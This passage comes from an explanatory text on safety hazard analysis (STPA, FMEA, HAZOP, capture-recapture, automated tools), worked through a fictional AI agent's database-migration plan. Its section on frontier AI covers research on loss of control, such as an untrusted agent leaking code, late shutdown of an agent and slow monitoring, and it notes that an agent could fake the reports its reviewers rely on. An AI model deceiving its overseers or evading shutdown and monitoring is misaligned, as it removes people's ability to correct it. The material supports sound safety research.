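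| Stopped too soon | The executor stops partway through the disk, and the company then sells the server | H-3 |

The first row doesn't fit either of the original hazards, so the analyst has to go back to step 1 and add a loss (L-3, leaked customer data) and a hazard (H-3, customer records on a machine outside the company's control). Without this row, a reviewer might decide that the safest change is to delete step 5.

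The last row applies only if the wipe takes time, as overwriting the whole disk would. For a single delete command, the analyst would mark the fourth type as not applicable.

An analyst keeps a row even if a safeguard seems to deal with it. Leveson and Thomas call STPA a worst-case method, because a safeguard may not work as intended. The backup in step 1 is supposed to make the wipe safe, but the analyst leaves the second row in the table and in step 4 examines the backup.

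### Step 4: why the executor would do it

A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action comes about. The controller may be broken, follow a bad rule, receive an unsafe command from another controller, or have a false process model. The analyst now works backwards from the second row of the table, in which the executor wipes the only usable copy of some records. A false process model could lead to this as follows:

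1. The backup tool writes a complete file to the old server's own disk and reports success.
2. The executor concludes that a safe backup exists.
3. Customers change their addresses during the copy, so the new server holds some old addresses, but the row counts match.
4. The executor redirects the application and reaches step 5. It believes that the new server has all the data and that the backup would cover any mistake.
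5. The wipe destroys the only correct copy of those addresses, along with the backup.

The tools worked as designed, and the executor reasoned correctly from what it believed. Leveson and Thomas warn that controllers often assume an earlier command had its intended effect, especially when they get no feedback about it. The executor did get feedback here, but the success message showed only that the file was complete.

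The analyst can find this gap without knowing where the backup is, by comparing what the message establishes ("the file is complete") with what the executor believes ("the backup is safe"). The reviewer can then ask where the file went.

The third row concerns the billing job. The executor would wipe the server if it believed that only the customer application used the database, and nothing in the control structure would correct that belief. The analyst has found the missing feedback but not the job itself, so someone still has to look for other programs that use the database.

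Step 4 of the analysis also covers safe commands that are carried out badly. Suppose that in step 4 of the plan, the agent redirects the application by making the old server's network name point to the new server. If the command in step 5 uses the same name, the executor will wipe the new server instead of the old one, even though the command was correct when the planner wrote it.

Beginners may get stuck writing loss scenarios, so *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure. The structure is also meant to help reviewers find gaps in a finished set of scenarios.

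### Turning the scenarios into constraints

Inverting an unsafe control action gives a constraint on the controller. For the second row, the executor must not wipe the old server while it holds the only usable copy of any record. But the executor in the scenario would have believed that it was following this rule. The company therefore also needs constraints that would expose the false belief:

- The executor must restore the backup on a third machine, with the old server disconnected, before the wipe.
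- The executor must compare the contents of the records on the two servers after customers have stopped writing to the old one.
- The executor must identify the server it wipes by its serial number instead of its network name.
- The company must keep the old server disconnected but intact for at least a month, and staff must report anything that stops working.
- The reviewer must approve the wipe separately, after seeing the results of these checks.
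- The company must not sell the old server until someone has confirmed that the wipe is complete.

Software could enforce some of these constraints by blocking the wipe command until the checks are done. STPA can lead the analyst to ask for a waiting period, but the analyst has to judge how long it should be. A month is long enough to expose the billing job, but it could miss a program that prepares the company's annual accounts.

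### Google's experience

Google has used STPA to study the reliability of its online services. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) quotes Falzone and Thomas's 2021 account of a pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects serious enough that doing the analysis up front "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

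The result is encouraging, but it depends on how people involved in the work judged what would have happened. Knowing about past incidents can also make the relevant defects easier to recognize. If each engineer spent half their time on the pilot, it took about five person-months. That might be reasonable for a service with millions of users, but not for a plan that runs once. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that later analyses took engineer-weeks and found hundreds of scenarios, some much more serious than others.

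They describe a failure of Google's "quota rightsizer", a program that reduces a service's allowance of computing resources if the service consistently uses less than it has. In 2021 the rightsizer received incorrect feedback about a critical service and calculated an allowance far below what the service was using. The system held the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it didn't notify anyone. When the reduction took effect, it caused a significant outage.

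The rightsizer had followed its rule correctly. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that engineers had paid a lot of attention to that rule but understood the feedback less well. They don't make clear whether they analysed the rightsizer before or after the outage, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence that it can predict outages.

It also suggests a weakness in the waiting period for the old server. A month's delay protects the company's income only if someone in accounts notices the missing invoices and knows whom to tell.

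### Applications to frontier AI

Researchers have recently applied STPA to the most advanced AI systems and the organizations that run them. Mylius used it on a design for stopping an untrusted agent from leaking an AI company's code and concluded that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) linked each part of a control loop to features of AI that could cause people to lose control. They turned these links into a set of prompts for analysts, which they tried on a fictional intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They point out that an AI system can be both a controller and a controlled process. The agent in the database example is both, since it controls the servers and the reviewer controls it.

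Barrett and colleagues analysed only a simple type of control system during operation. Their work doesn't fully cover groups of agents or systems that change their own training, and it doesn't address alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want. They consider it an open question whether the framework could apply to artificial general intelligence.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the database example. It uses public documents to model a coding agent inside a generic AI company. In the model, a safety and security team oversees the software engineers and the agent, and the company's codebase is the main controlled process. The paper defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes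 in time to prevent serious harm.

In one unsafe control action that Carlucci and colleagues describe, the safety team shuts down an instance of the agent too late, after it has produced harmful outputs. This could happen because the team recognizes the danger but has to wait for a decision procedure, or because the warning is stuck in a queue. The researchers also question whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay is fast enough. An agent that ran one command every ten seconds would run 180 in that time.

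They also used two related methods. One is for finding gaps in early design documents, and with it they found that published safety frameworks name someone who can expand an AI system's deployment but nobody who can reduce it. Companies may have given someone that authority without disclosing it. The other is for examining how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. Its results suggested that reviewers who read an agent's explanation alongside its code tend to confirm what the agent says it intended instead of judging the code independently. The same could happen to someone who reads a plan along with the planner's reasons for it.

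Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that these hazards occur in practice. They used one language model to generate candidate loss scenarios and a separate instance to group them, which they acknowledge could have affected which scenarios they considered. AI companies can check the specific possibilities they list, but the analysis doesn't establish how accurate or complete the list is.

### Objections and replies

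One objection to STPA is that its results depend on a control structure that the analyst chooses. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would plausibly have drawn a different structure and found different hazards. They reply that all qualitative safety methods require judgement, and that STPA records those judgements so that others can check them.

Leveson and Thomas add that confusing a command with feedback usually does little harm, because the analyst will examine it in step 4 instead of step 3. This reasoning covers mislabelled connections but not missing ones. If the analyst leaves the customer application out of the database example, neither step may reveal that customers are still placing orders. In its account of teaching STPA, Google reports that people found it very difficult to learn to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop. Google's slides for SREcon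 (2025), a conference for reliability engineers, describe the output of STPA as a comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss. That description is too strong, because the output depends on what the analyst includes.

Another problem is the amount of output. The database plan has five commands, which give 20 combinations with the four types. If each combination led to two unsafe control actions, and each of those had five loss scenarios, a reviewer would have 200 scenarios to read. At five minutes each, that would take almost 17 hours.

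Leveson and Thomas reply that analysts can rank the results by loss, since they link every result to at least one loss. The company could start with the scenarios that lead to permanent loss of customer data. But there might be a hundred of those, and the ranking wouldn't show which were likely. A guide from VTT, a Finnish research centre, treats prioritization as an extension to the basic method. Carlucci and colleagues didn't rank their results because they lacked data on how often the problems occur and how serious they would be.

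STPA also produces no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas argue that probabilities make sense for events that follow a stable random pattern, and that software and people don't behave that way. They give the example of an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but a reviewer still has to decide which precautions are worth the cost. Someone who considers only the worst case can always imagine another failure, such as a fire that destroys the third machine along with the old server. Rough estimates can help the reviewer decide when to stop. In the earlier fault-tree example, putting the backup on the old server's disk raised the chance of permanent loss from 0.05% to 5%. An STPA scenario can show how that loss would happen, and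 an estimate helps the company judge roughly how much to spend on preventing it.

Finally, "controlled process" is an odd term for a capable AI agent. Unlike a room whose temperature a thermostat controls, an agent can read its controller's instructions and write the reports the controller relies on. It may also think of a way to carry out its task that the reviewer never considered, so the reviewer can't have a complete model of what it will do.

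Leveson and Thomas partly answer this objection by distinguishing control from obedience. Air traffic controllers have authority over pilots, but pilots can disregard their instructions when safety requires it, and an analyst has to allow for this. For security problems, STPA also covers feedback that an adversary has faked. An analyst could apply the same reasoning to an agent's reports, whether the agent is deceptive or wrong. For the database plan, the reviewer shouldn't rely on the agent's word that the backup is on another machine, and the administrator can check the location directly.

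## Completeness: measuring how many hazards an analysis finds

A reviewer with 200 STPA scenarios for the database plan may still have missed the one that matters, because the number of scenarios doesn't show whether any are missing. Ladkin (2005), in *Ontological Analysis*, calls this the completeness question: have you thought of everything, and if so, how do you know? He argues that you can't answer it with common methods such as HAZOP and FMEA.

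### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of the real hazards that an analysis finds. Precision is the share of the reported hazards that are real, so false alarms lower it.

The database example is fictional, so the three facts missing from the agent's plan can serve as a full list of hazards. A reviewer who gives ten warnings, two of which match items on this list, has a recall of 67% and a precision of 20%. A reviewer who warns only about the backup has a recall of 33% and a precision of 100%.

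Nobody has a full list of a real system's hazards. Precision is somewhat easier to measure, because people can investigate each warning, although a hazard can be real without ever having caused a loss. In the mailing-list post *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, Ladkin (2016) quotes Drew Rae's view that one form of completeness has a definite answer in theory, but only if analysts can build a complete causal model of the system and keep it accurate. For the database plan, that model would have to include the billing job, so the analysts would need to know about it already.

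*Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (Taylor, 1981) proposes a more modest standard, that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they haven't investigated. This is useful to a reviewer, but it doesn't measure recall.

### Substitutes for the full list

Researchers who want a number have to replace the full list of hazards with something they can obtain, such as a list written by experts. Suppose the experts name 20 hazards, and a team finds 15 of them plus five others. The team's recall and precision both appear to be 75%. If the other five are real, its precision is 100%. If there are also 15 real hazards that neither the experts nor the team thought of, its recall is only 20 out of 40, or 50%. An expert list tends to make precision look too low, and it makes recall look too high when the experts and the team miss the same hazards.

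Experts also have to be willing to help. When Shebl and colleagues asked 56 hospital staff to comment on the two antibiotic FMEAs, only three replied. One, a consultant, pointed out that the teams had left out important failures, such as not checking for allergies.

Another option is to pool the findings of several teams and treat the pool as the full list. Recall then comes out too high, because the pool leaves out any hazards that every team missed. A team's recall also depends on which other teams took part. A team that found 20 of the 25 hazards in a pool has a recall of 80%, but if another team joins the study and adds 15 new hazards, the first team's recall falls to 50%.

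Researchers can also wait and see which accidents happen. This avoids relying on anyone's imagination, but if a team finds a hazard and the company removes it, that hazard causes no accident. The accidents that do happen therefore come disproportionately from hazards the team missed, which makes recall look too low. Rare hazards may not appear in the record at all. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, note that accidents may not have revealed every hazard even by the time a system goes out of service.

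### Comparisons with accidents and incidents

Few people have made such comparisons. Suokas notes in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* that empirical evaluations are uncommon, and Primatech's *On the ability of process hazard analysis to identify accidents* (2003) makes a similar complaint. One exception is Suokas and Pyy's *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, which evaluated HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods using 51 incident descriptions from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank.

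According to Suokas's figures, as summarized by Caseley and colleagues, analysts using HAZOP found 89% of the known hazards of the kinds that HAZOP is designed to look for, but only 71% of the hazards in accident reports. The second figure is more relevant to someone relying on a HAZOP, since an accident can come from a hazard outside the method's scope. In one of Suokas's cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

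The hospital FMEAs did worse, missing nine of the 22 reported incidents, or 41%. All nine were either omitted doses or prescriptions for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein. The gap would look smaller if kinds of failure were counted instead of incidents, because counting incidents gives the most weight to failures that happen often. But two extra rows in the worksheet would have covered all nine incidents.

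Accident investigations provide better evidence of why analyses miss hazards than of what share they miss. Kaszniak (2009), in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses*, draws on investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board and blames continued misapplication of the methods, which leaves hazards "either undetected or unappreciated". Unappreciated hazards complicate measurement because a simple count of recall can include them. At Texas City, such a count could have credited the HAZOP team with finding the problem with the high-level switch, even though the team dismissed it.

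*PHAs Common Misses Significant Risks*, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' list of common omissions, gives reasons that analyses miss risks, including too little team involvement and poor documentation of earlier incidents. It also lists failure to follow up on recommendations, which can lead to an accident even when the analysis finds every hazard.

Investigators can't calculate a typical miss rate from cases like these because they start with an accident and don't see the studies that prevented one. Tew and Bridges (2017) say in *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* that most studies address less than 10% of the hazards during start-up, shutdown and maintenance on running equipment. That percentage depends on an estimate of how many hazards there are in those phases, so it is best read as a judgement by consultants, though the Texas City case makes it believable that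 studies neglect these phases.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Two teams can use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many hazards they have missed, without waiting for accidents. The National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* traces the method back at least to the 19th century. Biologists catch some animals, mark them and release them, then catch a second sample. If half the animals in the second sample have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the population.

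For hazards, the first team's list takes the place of the marked animals. Suppose team A finds 30 hazards and team B finds 24, with 12 in common. Team A found 12 of team B's 24 hazards, or half. If team B's hazards are typical of all the hazards, team A found about half of the total, which must therefore be about 60. In general:

Estimated total = (hazards found by A × hazards found by B) ÷ hazards found by both

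In this example, the estimated total is 30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60 hazards. Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different hazards, so they found about 70% of the estimated total and missed about 18.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams are likely to notice the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. A large overlap is therefore a reason to be suspicious of the estimate. Suppose there are 60 hazards and the teams still find 30 and 24, but the obvious hazards raise the overlap from 12 to 20. The estimated total falls to 30 × 24 ÷ 20 = 36. The teams have found 34 different hazards, so their analysis looks 94% complete, but they have actually found only 57% of the hazards.

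The estimate can also be too high. If team A specializes in electrical problems and team B in human error, they may find only six hazards in common, which raises the estimate to 120.

Capture-recapture can estimate only the number of hazards that the teams had some chance of finding. If neither team has any way of learning about the billing job, it won't appear on either list, however independently the teams work, so it can't affect the estimate.

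The two hospital teams each listed 50 failures, with 17 in common, which gives an estimated total of about 147. Together they listed 83 different failures, or 56% of that estimate. The hospital could have learned from this that the teams had missed a lot, but not that both had overlooked omitted doses.

Caseley and colleagues applied the method to two contractors competing to supply equipment to the UK Ministry of Defence. Independent safety auditors compared the contractors' hazard lists halfway through the assessment and again at the end. These are the results once the halfway lists leave out optional features that the ministry later abandoned:

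| Stage | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | In common | Found by either | Estimated total | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 | 83% |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 | 98% |

At the end, each contractor alone had found an estimated 85% to 87% of the total. The improvement may be real, since both had more time to work on their lists. But both followed the same safety standard and used HAZOP, checklists and experience of similar projects. Part of the overlap probably came from those shared sources, so the true total could be well above 47.

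The result also depends on which hazards the auditors treat as the same, and a different auditor did the second comparison. Some matches required judgement, as when one contractor wrote "human error" and the other listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications. In the example with teams A and B, a more lenient auditor might count 15 matches instead of 12. The estimated total would then drop from 60 to 48, and the share found would rise from 70% to 81%, even though neither team had found any more hazards.

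Software engineers use the same calculation when they inspect code. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) describes using it to decide whether to inspect something again. It would be sensible to use it this way for plans too, but *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* warns that these models tend to produce extreme overestimates and underestimates. Short lists make this worse. If two reviewers of the database plan find five and four hazards, with two in common, the estimate is 10. With one in common it is 20, and with none the formula gives no estimate.

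### Experiments that compare methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group analysed software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each. Each system was also analysed once with each method, so a strong group or an easy system couldn't favour one method throughout. The students had two hours of training in each method and then two hours to apply it.

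| Method | Mean "recall" | Mean share of requirement types | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The groups listed software safety requirements, the rules software must follow to keep the system safe, rather than hazards. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner define recall as the number of requirements from one method divided by the number from all three. The three averages add up to 100%, which suggests that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted a requirement once for each method that produced it. By that measure, if all three groups wrote the same complete and correct list, each method would score 33%. STPA's 44% is its share of all the requirements the students listed, and a trivial requirement raises that share as much as an important one.

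STPA still produced significantly more requirements than either of the other methods, though it also took longer. It produced 36% more requirements than FMEA in total but only about 10% more per minute of work, so the extra time may explain some of the difference.

The 21 participants worked in groups that each submitted one report, so there are only nine reports, three for each method. An experiment with students can show which method helps beginners find more hazards after a short course, which is useful to a company whose reviewers have little training. It can't show which method would work best for engineers who have used FMEA for 20 years, because a method that gives beginners more prompts may be less helpful to people who already know what to look for.

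*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) is a case study in which experienced people applied both methods to a system that warns a driver of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. The combined list had 30 different hazards, eight of which only FMEA found. Each method also found software hazards that the other missed, which counts against the claim that FMEA can't deal with software. STPA gave more detailed causes.

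One author did the FMEA and another was responsible for the STPA, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst. The FMEA analyst had decades of industry experience, while the STPA analyst had at most five years in the field. STPA might have done better with a more experienced analyst, or the FMEA analyst might have found the same extra hazards with any method. A single case can show that FMEA can find software hazards, for example, but not how often it does.

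It can also refute a claim of completeness. *Hazard Analysis of Collision Avoidance System using STPA* (Sulaman, Abbas and colleagues, 2014) had reported the STPA results three years earlier and suggested that the method helps analysts with limited experience to identify "a complete set of catastrophic hazards". The later FMEA added eight hazards, and its analyst gave five of them the highest severity score, which meant catastrophic.

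*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* (Zikrullah, Kim and colleagues, 2021), from the Norwegian university NTNU, compares STPA with functional hazard analysis, in which analysts consider what happens if a system loses a function or performs it wrongly. The study examines each method's process, its handling of interactions between systems and their parts, and the requirements it produces, and concludes that STPA is the better choice. Emphasizing interactions favours STPA, which is fair if they are the main concern, but the result isn't evidence that STPA has higher recall for hazards in general.

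### What "finds more" means

People who say that one method finds more than another are often comparing different units. FMEA produces failure modes, HAZOP produces deviations, STPA produces unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, and a premortem produces reasons for failure. In the database plan, the mistake of keeping the backup on the old server might appear as one line in a premortem and as five scenarios in an STPA.

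Even within the collision-avoidance study, the counts depend on what is treated as one hazard. Sulaman and colleagues report that STPA and FMEA found 13 hazards in common, but two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA hazards. Counting by STPA hazards gives 11 in common and 11 that only STPA found, instead of the 13 and nine they report. In the 2014 paper, they also list incorrect brake pressure twice, once for a missing signal about the vehicle and once for a missing signal about the object ahead. They say the two hazards are the same and differ only in their causes. Merging them would reduce STPA's total from 22 to 21, the same as FMEA's.

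A fairer comparison would give several teams per method the same information and the same number of hours. People who didn't know which method each team had used would then merge duplicates and count something every method can produce, such as justified changes to the database plan. "Put the backup on another machine" would count once, whether it came from one line in a premortem or five STPA scenarios. They would also need to weight each change by the losses it prevents, because keeping the old server until the next invoices have gone out helps the company more than several small improvements to the copying step.

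## Automated hazard analysis from engineering models

People who analyse a system by hand often stop following a chain of effects after a few links because they run out of time or concentration. Engineers gave this work to software long before language models existed. They described a system in a formal model, using a notation with fixed rules, and the software traced the effects of each fault or deviation through the model.

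### Graphs with signed arrows

HAZOP programs from the 1990s mostly used signed directed graphs. Each node stands for a quantity, such as flow or temperature, and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. A plus sign on an arrow means the two quantities move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions.

The reactor from the HAZOP example, in which a line feeds in chemical B and cooling water carries away the heat, gives a graph with four nodes:

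| Arrow | Sign | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feed flow → temperature | + | More B reacts and gives off more heat |
| Cooling flow → temperature | − | More water carries away more heat |
| Temperature → pressure | + | Pressure builds up in a hotter reactor |
| Temperature → cooling flow | + | A controller opens the cooling valve as the reactor heats up |

The modeller also attaches faults and consequences to the nodes. "Feed valve sticks open" causes high feed flow, "cooling pump stops" causes low cooling flow, and high pressure can lead to "reactor bursts".

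To examine the deviation "more pressure", the software works backwards. The only arrow into pressure is a positive one from temperature, so the cause must be high temperature. Temperature has a positive arrow from feed flow and a negative one from cooling flow, so the software considers high feed flow and low cooling flow as causes. The fault attached to high feed flow is a stuck feed valve, and the fault attached to low cooling flow is a stopped cooling pump. The software then finds the consequence of high pressure, which is a burst reactor, and writes one row for each fault.

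Multiplying the signs along a path gives its overall effect. The path from feed flow through temperature to pressure has two plus signs, which multiply to plus, so more feed raises pressure. A second path runs through the controller, from feed flow to temperature, cooling flow, temperature again and then pressure. Its signs are plus, plus, minus and plus, which multiply to minus, so more feed lowers pressure along this path. The graph contains no amounts, so the software can't determine which effect is larger. The controller could probably handle 2% more feed but perhaps not twice as much. A program that always uses the worst case reports a possible burst for both increases.

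The plus or minus sign on an arrow can also be wrong for changes in one direction. In *Computer-Aided Hazard Identification*, Larkin, Rushton and colleagues describe a column with a gas inlet in its side. If the liquid rises above the inlet, less gas gets in, so the arrow from liquid level to gas flow should be negative. But a negative arrow also implies that a low level lets in extra gas, which is normally false. HAZID, the program that Larkin and colleagues were developing at Loughborough University, therefore has codes for arrows that apply only to changes in one direction.

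HAZID has a library with a small graph for each type of equipment. It joins these graphs according to the plant's drawings, so engineers don't have to draw the graph of a whole plant.

### Comparisons with human teams

Vaidhyanathan, Venkatasubramanian and Dyke (1996) report the best published result for this kind of software in *HAZOPExpert*. They tested their program on a refinery plant that removes ammonia and hydrogen sulfide from water, where a human team had already examined 135 deviations and recorded 32 causes and 32 consequences. HAZOPExpert found all of them. It could examine 734 deviations in about an hour because it didn't have to group equipment together to save time. In one case it traced the effects of a low level in a drum to a vessel downstream, where escaping oil would gum up the equipment.

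The developers ran this test themselves and don't report how many of the program's additional findings were real. HAZOPExpert also couldn't handle two of the basic guide words: "reverse", because it couldn't trace effects upstream, and "other than", which it couldn't use to examine start-up, shutdown and maintenance. If Bridges and Clark are right that most major accidents happen during non-routine work, the second gap is serious.

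HAZID did less well on plants that its developers hadn't used to improve it. McCoy and Chung (2001), in *Trial of the “HAZID” Tool for Computer-Based HAZOP Emulation*, report that it found between 33% and 60% of the scenarios from conventional HAZOPs. A second human team might not have done much better, since each of the two hospital FMEA teams found only 17 of the other's 50 failures, or 34%. The methods and settings differ too much for a close comparison, but a program that doesn't find all of one team's scenarios hasn't necessarily missed real hazards.

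McCoy and Chung also ran HAZID on a 558-item model of a gas-cleaning plant belonging to the nuclear company BNFL. The program listed 367 potential hazards in 91 minutes, which showed that it could handle a plant of realistic size. McCoy and Chung didn't compare the list with a human team's, so the trial doesn't show how accurate the list was.

### Too many results

Wakeman, Chung and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Hazard Identification*, compared an early version of HAZID's analysis program with a published HAZOP of a chemical plant. The program gave about ten causes for each set of consequences, compared with about two in the human report. Some of the extra causes were impossible, such as a blocked pipe when the liquid was clean and wouldn't freeze. Others were repetitive. Where the human team wrote that a valve might be closed by mistake, the program listed every valve on the line.

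They added four filters, which removed scenarios that the plant's fluids made impossible, merged similar faults, deleted repeated scenarios and replaced repeated groups of causes with a reference to an earlier row. In their judgement, the shorter report lost nothing valuable. They also thought a program could be useful without finding every hazard, but that it would probably take more effort than it saved if only one in every 20 scenarios was new and interesting.

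Filters of this kind can't determine whether 2% more feed would burst the reactor, because that requires numerical data. McCoy (1999), in *Combining qualitative and quantitative reasoning to support hazard identification by computer*, investigated whether programs must use such data to control which hazards they report. Using it shortens the report, but someone has to supply it.

In *An Expert User's Trial of the HAZID System for Computer-Aided HAZOP Emulation* (McCoy, Crawley and Chung, 2004), an experienced safety engineer reviewed HAZID's results for a small gas plant. HAZID's analysis took less than 35 seconds. Redrawing the plant and entering the data about its fluids took about three hours, but a company whose drawings were already in the right format would need at most half that time. McCoy and colleagues give a rule of thumb of three hours per major item for a conventional HAZOP,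 so the plant's nine items would need 27 hours of meetings, or 162 person-hours for a team of six.

The program saves much less than this because its developers meant it to prepare for a HAZOP, not replace one. Someone also has to read the output, which filled about 24 screens. The engineer found reading it more intense than a team meeting, where people get more chances to rest their minds. HAZID also often predicted excessive pressure where it wasn't credible. McCoy and colleagues expect the program to remove about half of the simple mistakes and non-issues before a HAZOP. The plant was a training example with at least 45 known errors, but they don't report how many of these HAZID found.

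A decade later, Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* that attempts to partly automate HAZOP "do not seem to be fully satisfactory".

### Generating fault trees and FMEA tables

Engineers can also describe how each component fails and let software work out the combined effects. In HiP-HOPS, a method that Yiannis Papadopoulos and colleagues developed, the engineer writes a short rule for each fault at a component's output, stating which internal failures and input faults would cause it. The software starts from an unwanted outcome and traces each fault back to its causes until it has a complete fault tree.

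In the earlier fault-tree example, either of two pumps could supply a tank with enough water. Suppose that both pumps run on the same power supply. Pump A delivers nothing if it breaks (A) or the power fails (S), and pump B delivers nothing if it breaks (B) or the power fails (S). With a plus sign for "or" and a multiplication sign for "and", as Teikari writes them, the tank runs dry if:

(A + S) × (B + S) = A×B + A×S + S×B + S

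The power failure is enough by itself, so the two middle combinations are redundant. This leaves S + A×B, which means the tank runs dry if the power fails or if both pumps break. If the engineer gives each pump its own power supply and runs the software again, the new result contains no single failure that would run the tank dry.

The software can then turn the tree into an FMEA table by listing what each failure contributes to. In the row for pump A, it would record that the pump's failure does no harm alone but empties the tank if pump B also fails. A handwritten FMEA usually leaves out such combinations.

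AltaRica, a modelling language from France, describes each component as a set of states, such as "working" and "failed", with events that move it from one state to another. This lets software examine the order of events as well as their combination. In the database move, it matters whether a disk in the new server fails before or after step 5, because until then the company can go back to the old server.

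These tools would find the mistake with the agent's backup if the engineering model recorded that the backup was on the old server's disk. They reliably find shared dependencies, but only those that somebody has entered.

### Generating unsafe control actions

In his doctoral research at MIT, John Thomas, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, developed a formal method for finding unsafe control actions. The analyst lists the conditions that affect whether a command is safe, and software generates every combination of them. For each combination, or context, the analyst or a set of rules determines whether giving the command would lead to a hazard, and whether withholding it would.

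For the wipe command in step 5, the analyst might choose three conditions with two values each, which gives eight contexts:

| New server has every record | Backup elsewhere has every record | Another program needs the old database | Is wiping unsafe? | Contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Yes or no | Yes | Yes: the program can't read its data | 4 |
| No | No | No | Yes: records may have no other copy | 1 |
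| Yes in at least one of the two | | No | No | 3 |

Software can reduce the table to a rule that allows the wipe only if no other program needs the old database and a complete copy exists elsewhere.

It can also find conflicts. Suppose the analyst adds a fourth condition, that the old server leaves the company today. Not wiping the server is then unsafe too, because customer data would leave with it. In five of the 16 contexts, both wiping and not wiping are hazardous. No rule for the executor can resolve these conflicts, so the company has to delay the sale.

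Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, who ran the student experiment comparing STPA with fault trees and FMEA, also built XSTAMPP, a set of open-source tools for STPA. The tools can generate these tables and turn the unsafe contexts into logical formulas for a model checker, a program that searches every state a formal model can reach for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it prints the sequence of events that led to it.

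Suppose a model of the database move lets a customer place an order at any time, and the rule is that no order may disappear. The model checker would soon produce a sequence that breaks this rule: the copy finishes, the row counts match, a customer places an order, and the agent redirects the application and then wipes the old server. The order is lost in the gap between steps that the procedural HAZOP found only through a broad reading of "too early".

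The tables grow quickly. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 contexts. Tools can reduce the number by covering every combination of only a few conditions at a time, but they may then miss a hazard that depends on more conditions. Leaving out a condition is worse. Without the column for other programs, the wipe table has only four contexts, and three of them look safe even though the billing job would stop in all four.

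### Checking a plan step by step

Researchers in classical AI planning, which predates language models, describe each action by its preconditions, which must be true before it, and its effects, which are true after it. A program called a plan validator starts from a description of the initial situation and goes through the plan's steps in order. If a step's precondition is false, the validator rejects the plan and identifies the step. Otherwise it updates the situation and continues. At the end, it checks whether the goal is met.

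The database plan might look like this:

| Step | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up | The old server has the data | A backup is on the old server's disk |
| 2. Copy | The old server has the data | The new server has the data |
| 3. Row count | Both servers have the data | The agent has compared the counts |
| 4. Redirect | The new server has the data | The application uses the new server |
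| 5. Wipe | The agent has compared the counts | The old server's disk is empty |

If the goal is only for the application to use the new server with all the data on it, the plan is valid. If the goal also requires a backup, the validator rejects the plan because step 5 deletes everything on the disk, including the backup. If the model wrongly lists the backup as being on another machine, the validator accepts the plan.

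The validator's answer is therefore certain, but only about the model. In this model, a copy always contains all the data, so the validator can't find the missing orders. The billing job isn't in the model, so the validator can't find the missing invoices either. A reviewer who sees the word "valid" could easily trust the result too much.

Validation also assumes that the executor carries out every step correctly. A reviewer could look for hazards by validating altered versions of the plan too, each with one step left out, one step repeated or two neighbouring steps swapped. A five-step plan has 14 such versions, which a computer can check almost instantly.

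CHECKOP, a program from the same Loughborough research as HAZID, takes a description of a chemical plant and a set of operating instructions and produces a HAZOP report (Palmer and Chung, 2009, *An automated system for batch hazard and operability studies*). It simulates how the instructions affect the state of the equipment and uses rules to test for hazards (Palmer, 2008, *Computer-aided hazard identification of batch operations*). CHECKOP is the closest of the older programs to a reviewer of AI plans, since its input is a written sequence of actions and a description of the system they will act on.

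### The cost of building the model

In the 2004 trial, preparing the drawing took about 300 times as long as analysing it. This comparison leaves out most of the work, because HAZID already had its equipment library. Larkin and colleagues describe how safety experts held a small HAZOP for each type of equipment to find its faults and their consequences.

Electronic drawings didn't provide all the information HAZID needed. At BNFL, the database contained the whole plant, but at first it didn't record which valves were normally closed, and some connections between drawings were wrong. McCoy and Chung also had to match the equipment names in the database to the models in HAZID's library. An (2010) developed tools for testing those models so that users could have more confidence in HAZID's output.

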